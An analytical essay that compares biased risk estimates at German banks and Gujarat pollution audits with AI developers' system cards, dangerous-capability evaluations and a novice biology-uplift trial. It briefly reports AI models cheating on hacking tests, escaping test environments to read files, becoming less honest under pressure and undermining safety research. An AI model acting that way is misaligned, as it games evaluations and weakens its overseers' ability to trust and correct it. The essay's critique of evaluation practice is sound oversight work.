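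The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, with one loan under each set of rules. German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the risk of the same event. The estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

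The bias was also larger for the safest borrowers, where the capital formula is steepest and lowering a risk estimate therefore saves the most capital. The economists sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by estimated risk. In the safest group, the banks predicted that 0.06% of loans would default and 0.53% did, almost nine times as many. In the riskiest group, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Part of this contrast is a statistical artefact, because sorting loans by estimated risk tends to put those whose estimates happened to be too low in the safest group. When the economists classified companies by the average estimate across banks, which avoids most of this problem, the bias was only about 7% larger for relatively safe companies than for relatively risky ones.

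Banks that were short of capital also gave lower probabilities than well-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. Larger banks lowered their estimates less than smaller ones, which fits the explanation less well, although the economists had no firm expectation about size.

Whether or not anyone intended it, the banks were required to hold too little capital against the unsecured part of these loans. Using actual default rates would have raised the requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

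The bias appeared in new loans. For model-based loans made in the year after the reform, the banks underestimated 2009 defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made the year before it, and 2010 defaults by a full point more. Loans under the fixed weights showed no such difference. Estimates for existing borrowers hardly changed when a supervisor approved a model and the portfolio moved to the new rules; a sudden drop would have attracted attention.

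A bank couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but some of the inputs were matters of opinion, such as the quality of a company's management. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record bad news of this kind once it raised the amount of capital they had to hold. They do not allege fraud. A loan officer who doesn't write down a doubt hasn't falsified anything, and neither has an AI developer that stops testing once it has a convenient score.

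### What the banks charged

A bank also estimates a borrower's risk when it sets the interest rate, and it loses money if that estimate is too low. The German banks charged higher rates on the loans they described to supervisors as safer, and the supervisors did not see those rates. The pattern held even for loans to the same company in the same period, which suggests that the banks knew the risk estimates they reported were too low.

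The evidence on interest rates is based on less data than the evidence on defaults. The central bank's records do not include interest rates, so the economists worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts. They could do this for only 11,759 observations, while the default estimates use almost 300,000.

At least part of the gap could also have an innocent explanation. Suppose several banks estimate a company's risk honestly but with some error. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, and only its estimate enters the records. The recorded estimates would then be too low on average, even if no bank had lowered its estimate on purpose. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. But a bank that was sincerely too optimistic should have charged a low interest rate, and these banks charged high ones.

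Alternatively, supervisors may have tied banks to outdated models while lending staff could update interest rates freely. If so, banks with more freedom should have produced better estimates. Banks using an advanced version of the rules had more freedom because they also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. Their loans had lower risk weights and higher losses than other model-based loans, the opposite of what this explanation predicts, but the differences were too uncertain to settle the matter. Most likely, banks knew about some of the bias, but the data can't show how much.

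### What approval did and did not achieve

The study shows that approval left a large bias in place, but not that approval was useless. Every bank that used its own estimates to set its capital had an approved model, so nobody knows how low the estimates would have gone without approval.

Timing helps explain why the approved models underestimated default risk. While a portfolio was waiting for approval, the bank wanted its model to look accurate, and a low estimate did not reduce the capital it had to hold. After approval, a low estimate did reduce that capital, which saved the bank money. The supervisor had therefore judged the model on a record from a period when the bank had little reason to underestimate risk. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers were more likely to default, but they set the overall level of default risk too low.

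Supervisors also had less data than the economists, because they assessed models one at a time. Suppose a model covers 1,000 independent loans and predicts that 1.8% will default in a year, when the true rate is 2.6%. If the model were right, there would be about 18 defaults, give or take 4. A supervisor who accepts no more than a 5% chance of faulting a sound model would need at least 26 defaults to fault this one. With a true rate of 2.6%, that happens only about half the time. Real defaults also cluster in bad years, so a bank could blame the economy for the extra defaults.

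Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to any model that determined their capital. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion. They still prefer simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however risky the bank judges those assets to be.

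### A floor under the banks' estimates

The Basel Committee compromised in 2017. It kept the banks' models for many loans but raised the minimum default probability a bank may enter, which matters most for the safest borrowers. It also introduced an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its total capital requirement. ISLA's *Basel III*, a guide from a securities lending association, explains that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models must be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard rules. The European Union put the floor into law in 2024.

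Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard rules, which would require €8 billion of capital at 8%. If the bank's own models produce a figure of €80 billion, it can use that figure and hold €6.4 billion. If they produce €60 billion, it must use €72.5 billion and hold €5.8 billion.

The floor thus combines a best estimate with a conservative bound. The bank's estimate is used unless it falls too far below a figure that the bank doesn't control, and the bank gains nothing by going lower than that. But the bound is only as cautious as the standard rules, and it doesn't correct bias in estimates above the floor.

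The German data suggest that a typical bank could have kept its underestimates under this floor, and that only the banks with the lowest risk weights would have had to hold more capital. Collateral reduced the average risk weight under the fixed rules to 61.6%, and the model-based loans averaged 49.0%. Since the two groups had about the same amount of collateral, the floor for the model-based loans would have been roughly 72.5% of 61.6%, or 45%, which is below their actual average. This calculation is rough, because the floor applies to a bank's total and the reforms also changed the standard rules.

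### Auditors whom the factories chose

Gujarat's High Court set up a system of private audits of factories in 1996, after inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the regulator.

Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average (roughly $480), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

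*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

At the reformed plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

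### What changed in Gujarat

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect a check. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. If plants had tuned their equipment to comply by a narrow margin, the engineers would have found the same cluster just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

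The reform cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At reformed plants, 39% of the particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied at a reformed plant. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely bring in more honest ones. When auditors' reports were compared with the engineers' readings, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically clear.

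Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants about six months after the last audits, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, the only ones for which an honest report was a serious threat. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit.

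The experiment clearly shows that an outsider whom the plant selects and pays can be very unreliable. It doesn't show that changing selection and pay would have been enough, because the reform also introduced repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues argue that these changes depended on each other, because a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose. Their argument is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it. They have some separate evidence on the bonus, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when it began. But they didn't randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump.

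The researchers also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a crowded market, whereas AI evaluators are few and benefit from a reputation for rigour. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Evaluators of unreleased models also depend on developers for access, so a developer can reward a lenient evaluator with early access to the next model, even without paying it. The rules for choosing reviewers, such as Anthropic's for its Risk Reports, therefore matter as well as the reviewers' qualifications.

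Repeat measurements could be adapted to AI evaluations fairly easily. A second team could rerun a random fifth of a developer's dangerous-capability evaluations on the same model, without the developer knowing in advance which ones. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where the engineers followed the same standard procedure as the auditors. If the second team gets a higher score, the developer may have deliberately understated its result, or the second team may just be better at eliciting the model's capabilities. The developer would at least have to explain the difference.

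The sizes of the effects are less useful because a bank always saved capital by lowering an estimate, whereas an AI developer sometimes benefits from making its model look more capable. The economists could also average over hundreds of thousands of loans and hundreds of plants, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models.

The most important difference is that defaults and emissions can be measured afterwards. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9% by the developer's estimate and 99.0% in reality. A decade without one would be almost no evidence about which figure was correct, whereas the German banks' much smaller error was visible within a year once someone pooled the loans. Outsiders can repeat a developer's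 tests, but for harms this rare they have no record of outcomes that would expose a bias in how the developer converts test scores into risk estimates.

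## Outside critiques of developers' system cards

Without a record of outcomes, outside critics have to judge an AI developer's tests and reasoning. Most of what they can see is in the system card (Google calls it a model card), the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Critics who read these cards closely in 2025 and 2026 often could not see how the published results led to the developer's conclusion.

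### Unexplained verdicts and weak tests

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. He stated his conclusion in the title of his essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Stein-Perlman argued that the companies report strong results and then call the model safe without explaining the connection. He also argued that they elicit their models' abilities poorly, so the scores are too low. A company could have either problem without the other. It might test a model thoroughly but never say why the result is reassuring, or it might explain its reasoning clearly but apply it to a poorly elicited score.

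In its system card for o3, OpenAI did not explain what test results would have led it to conclude that its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was nearing the limit of its usefulness. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to provide such help, but could not yet do so.

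Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but accepted that better elicitation would take more resources. The missing explanations are therefore harder to excuse.

### How Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the biology threshold

Google DeepMind's reasoning about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is the easiest to follow, because the company published a card in spring 2025 and a much longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that summer. A model reaches DeepMind's biological threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

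DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, and the model beat the best earlier Gemini on all of them. Experts also read its answers to open-ended questions and found some technically precise and potentially actionable. DeepMind gave no scores for the open-ended questions. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold because it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages of an attack.

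The multiple-choice tests can't support that conclusion. As DeepMind itself explained, an attacker needs the knowledge they test but also needs much else, so a model that fails them is probably harmless. A model that does well on them might be harmless or dangerous. Gemini did well, although readers could not tell from DeepMind's charts, which compared it only with other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

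The rule-out therefore depended on how the experts read the open-ended answers, but DeepMind did not name the bottleneck stages, say how many of them the model could help with, or describe what consistent help would look like. Its conclusion also uses a higher standard for assistance than its threshold does. A novice who gets past three obstacles with the model's help and past the fourth with a textbook has had significant assistance, even though the model did not help "completely".

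The verdict may still have been right. DeepMind also paid outside specialists to play attackers and plan an attack with an earlier version of the model. The specialists found the model's steps too general to enable a malicious actor. This evidence is relevant, but DeepMind summarised it in a sentence or two and left out the plans' grades.

### A hacking result that set off the alarm

DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability, well below the level that would require stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cut their cost at least tenfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert but, according to DeepMind, did not reach the level.

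The main evidence was a set of about 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them as hard as the work of an experienced professional. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, reported that the model had solved four of the 12 and still struggled with "most" of them. In the summer report, a newer version had solved six, and Google changed "most" to "many" but kept the same verdict.

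DeepMind did not explain how solved challenges translate into an attacker's costs. It could reasonably have argued that solving six out of 12 challenges is well short of the level. If the cost of an attack is spread evenly over tasks like these and the model does half of them for free, the cost falls by half, but a tenfold cut would require the model to do nine-tenths of the work. A critic could object that costs are not spread evenly, or that the model might speed up the tasks it cannot finish alone. DeepMind published neither the argument nor the score that would have changed its conclusion, so critics had nothing definite to dispute. Stein-Perlman, writing before the summer report, thought the cyber results were low enough to suggest safety and objected only to the missing thresholds.

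OpenAI's reasoning had a similar gap. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges without using the internet, yet OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them and did not explain what would be sufficient.

Anthropic did publish thresholds for many of its tests, but some were odd. One test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and a model would reach the threshold for concern if it matched or beat human experts on more than 80% of them (at least 27). In its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that both models had beaten the experts on 17, "well below the threshold of concern". But if ties are rare, a model exactly as good as an expert should beat the expert on about half the questions, which is 16 or 17. Under this threshold, a model therefore had to be far better than an expert before it counted as giving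 a novice dangerous help. Stein-Perlman called the threshold absurd. Anthropic did warn that the human grading made this test unreliable, and it used several others.

### The same model with different scores

The clearest numbers on elicitation come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks built by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the weak solution it started from, and 1 means it matched a good solution written by a human expert.

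Anthropic ran four of these tasks for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card in early 2025. The new model averaged 0.24, and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the predecessor on the same tasks, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

In the card, Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce in future. Stein-Perlman assumed that the real reason was weaker elicitation, but allowed that there might be a good explanation. Scoring may explain some of the gap, since METR's method takes the best of several runs, while Anthropic reported an average. The next card, for the Claude 4 models, did not include RE-Bench, so readers never learned how much difference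 the scoring made. Anthropic now relied on in-house tasks and a staff survey to test for the ability to automate AI research.

The way a test is scored can greatly change the result. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, its only test of AI research ability. In the May update, it corrected the same model's score to 0.73, almost five times as high, after recalculating it "using METR's methodology". (Stein-Perlman gives the new figure as about 0.72.) The summer report describes this method, which gives the model a total of 32 hours on a task, divided into, say, 43 runs of 45 minutes, and counts only the best run.

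Google did not change its conclusion or most of the surrounding text. In the May card, the table listed 0.73, while the discussion still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and called it "far from matching human performance". In the summer report, DeepMind wrote that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. The model had still not triggered the alert, it explained, because DeepMind had set the threshold above human performance, reasoning that short, self-contained tasks are especially easy for AI.

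That is a sensible reason, because the dangerous capability in question is automating the whole of AI research, and RE-Bench covers a small part of it. But a reader in May would have thought the model was safe because it was much worse than people, and a reader in July learned that it could equal people and still count as safe. DeepMind gave neither the value of the threshold nor the date when it was set, so readers can't tell whether it chose a lenient threshold before the correction and applied it fairly, or chose one afterwards to fit the verdict.

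Counting the best attempt makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt is best, as a researcher usually can on RE-Bench. On one task, where the score is hidden, DeepMind averaged the runs instead. Anthropic also used the average in a test of unusual biological knowledge, because an attacker would have no way of telling which answer was correct. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but would have scored 0.81 if the best of 30 answers had counted. Stein-Perlman wanted the other results to come with reasoning that readers could similarly follow and disagree with.

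On AI research tasks, Anthropic had cut the number of attempts from ten to one. It had once argued that a model that succeeds one time in ten could probably be improved easily, so a single success should count. Stein-Perlman still found that argument convincing.

Stein-Perlman's most extreme case is from Meta, which ran some hacking tests so poorly that other researchers raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model had no dangerous hacking ability was still correct, but its readers had no way of knowing that, or that the testing behind it was worthless.

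### The effect of larger budgets

Later research suggests that the elicitation problem is growing. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how scores depend on the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model may process before the test stops. It reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did.

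The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these findings, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Scores in mathematics and hacking kept rising well beyond the usual limits, but scores on a medical benchmark stopped improving early. In the hacking tests, the researchers also told the model whether each attempt had worked, which is realistic for hacking but would not be for growing a pathogen.

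Scores can also overstate a model's capabilities if it cheats. According to The Decoder, AISI found that models cheat on hacking tests by searching for solutions online or attacking the system that hosts the test. Anthropic noticed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found the answer to one challenge in a file and did not carry out the break-in. A higher score from an outside tester is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

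### Checking the cards against a standard

Reed and colleagues were more systematic than Stein-Perlman, who acknowledged choosing examples to make a point. In October 2025 they assessed the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a threat, its design and grading, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and interpretation. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

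For most tests, two of the researchers rated the report independently and then settled their disagreements with the third. They showed the companies their ratings before publishing. The Claude report met at least part of 11 of the 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. OpenAI's results varied, with 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

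The companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. These include giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the absence of the last two.

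Reed and colleagues also show how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. It disclosed in the card that each question had one correct answer, but did not explain how this easier format might affect the results. When the test's creators ran both models on a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the card would therefore have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on the test. OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring the creators' recommendation about the format, which was published after the o3 card.

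The comparison has limits. The companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, and the researchers picked three of the most open developers, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. STREAM also leaves out trials with human participants and attack exercises by experts, which may matter a great deal to a biology verdict. A developer could also test its model poorly, with one attempt and no tools, and still earn the credit by documenting this perfectly. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for summarising test reports, calls this "safetywashing" and warns that completeness measures documentation, "not the rigor of the underlying evaluation".

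### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

In 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of a Norwegian research institute, similarly examined Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the work. The centre assessed the documentation but did not test the models. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google.

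Some things had improved since Stein-Perlman's essay. Leading developers had begun to say that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities, as Stein-Perlman noted in a follow-up, so they no longer had to defend the most doubtful claims that a model lacked them. Anthropic had also published unfavourable results from AISI in its own card. As recently as January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* had criticised cards for frequently mentioning outside evaluators only in general terms. CAISS found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has seen the test answers during training). Even so, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

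CAISS's main criticism was that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards refused some test questions or handed them to an older model, so independent testers had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. The public could not use Mythos 5. By the time CAISS published, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide because of a US export-control order, and for a time no outsider could rerun any of the tests.

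The centre also objected to how Anthropic presented bad news. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate AI behaviour. The model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all this, but Simula says it placed these findings "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and CAISS considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

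In its launch announcement, Anthropic had said that misaligned behaviour was low overall and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. That can be true despite a sevenfold rise in one kind of misaligned behaviour, because the average across all kinds can still stay flat. The rise could be from 1% to 7% or from 0.01% to 0.07%, and a safety researcher would want to know about it in either case. Someone who read only the announcement would have missed it. CAISS found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as industry-wide.

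The centre also found that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who tests such a model to check the developer's estimate may mistake the safeguard's effect for a limit on the model's ability, and so agree with a low estimate for the wrong reason.

Anthropic was more direct in a later card, writing near the front that Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It also reported that an outside partner had caught the model exploiting a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

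### Interest, haste, secrecy or immature methods

When a system card omits a threshold, someone who reads only the card usually can't tell whether the developer is hiding it, ran out of time, wants to keep it from attackers or never had one. Comparing successive documents and outside tests helps a little.

Haste is a reasonable explanation for some of the gaps in Google's reporting, but probably not for those that remained after the company had extra weeks to fix them. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published any safety documentation, and Fortune reported that the six-page card that followed also drew criticism. Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and promised a fuller report. It later published that report, which explained the RE-Bench verdict. But the paragraph justifying the biology verdict was word for word the same as in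 May, and the human scores were still missing.

Secrecy doesn't explain those missing scores either, because other researchers had already published them. It better explains why DeepMind didn't discuss the bottleneck stages, since a list of the steps where amateurs fail would help an amateur. Anthropic withheld some of its biological thresholds and results as sensitive, but gave the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent party also publicly confirm that the withheld details are sound. If such reviewers regularly found that the full evidence supported the verdicts, secrecy would look like the real reason for the gaps.

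The science is also young. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that evaluations may give models less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than they would have in real use. AISI, which doesn't sell models, provides the best evidence that this can happen without a commercial motive. It used the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its own earlier estimates, warned at the time that this might be too low, and later showed that it was. Immature methods therefore explain a good part of the weak elicitation, but not why developers leave existing thresholds unstated. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI's policy already provides for "indicative thresholds" set in advance, which the company could publish.

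The remaining explanation is the developer's interest, and the evidence for it is mixed. Google let Gemini make several attempts and choose among them for its headline coding score, while its first RE-Bench figure counted single attempts, which looks self-serving. But Google also allowed far more attempts at each hacking challenge than on most of its advertised benchmarks, and it corrected the RE-Bench score upwards itself. Its verdicts stayed the same as the evidence got worse, which is more suspicious, though a high threshold chosen in advance for good reasons would also produce that pattern.

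Internal records could settle much of this by showing when a developer set each threshold and when the results came in, how long staff had to interpret them, and whether a worrying score led to more checks than a reassuring one. A longer series of system cards would also help. If later corrections raised dangerous-capability scores about as often as they lowered them, immature methods would be the likelier cause. If nearly all corrections raised the scores, the developer's self-interest would be a more plausible cause, though poor elicitation alone can also make the original scores too low.

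Developers could make some of this evidence public with little effort. For a trial in which volunteers planned a biological attack with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that it had set in advance an average score of 80% as the threshold for dangerous capability. The two groups with access to the model averaged 50% and 57%. Readers cannot verify that Anthropic set the threshold first, but they could have if it had registered the number with an outside body before the trial began.

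## Biological weapons thresholds: a cautious classification and the evidence since

In early 2025, developers still ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in their system cards. But that May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with safeguards designed for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, although it had not established that Opus 4 could. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI took similar positions within about three months. Researchers have since tried to find out whether the caution was necessary, but they still can't tell.

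### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting them against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

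The burden of proof was therefore on Anthropic. The company acknowledged that it didn't know whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said the policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, later said the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but the company started preparing them because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The safeguards were ready when Opus 4 launched, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

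The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic designed them to stop long, detailed help with a weapons project, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. Its files are so large that copying them at that speed would give the company time to notice the theft.

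### Three more developers

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to trigger the company's alert for biological and chemical weapons, and did not rule out that the model had also reached the actual threshold. xAI reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on biology tests, and said it had added filters for requests related to biological and chemical weapons.

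All four companies now accepted that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks, because they used many of the same kinds of tests, and models were doing so well on them that the results could no longer reassure anyone. After Anthropic's cautious classification, a competitor with a similar model would also have looked careless if it had ruled out the danger.

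The companies differed more in what they revealed about their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each outlined their classifiers and published some evidence that these were hard to evade. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its own, and xAI did not explain what its filters were or how well they worked.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether these models help novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

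The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

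Results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing and maintaining human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but dropping those who left early weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

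Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step, except the last step of one task. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but it did not clearly help them finish.

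The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered the main outcome before the participants began, and the analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know the group assignments either. These precautions left the Forum much less room to influence the result than a developer has when interpreting its own tests.

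### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The result was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with large effects in either direction. The main interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Only nine people completed the central tasks, and if two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have been ahead.

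The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than anyone had expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had less than a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

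The researchers conclude that these models probably gave modest uplift, since the pooled analysis makes an uplift above 2.6 times unlikely. That is a fair summary, but whether "modest" is reassuring depends on the threat. A biosecurity official would not call the effect small if AI more than doubled the number of untrained people who could carry out such work.

The models looked far more helpful in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices did about equally well with and without AI.

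The hands-on skill that laboratory work demands may explain part of the gap between the two studies. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who had AI became less convinced over time that it was helping. But the models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with hands-on skill. They often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't tell.

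*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns against relying on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. One result of the trial supports this warning. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

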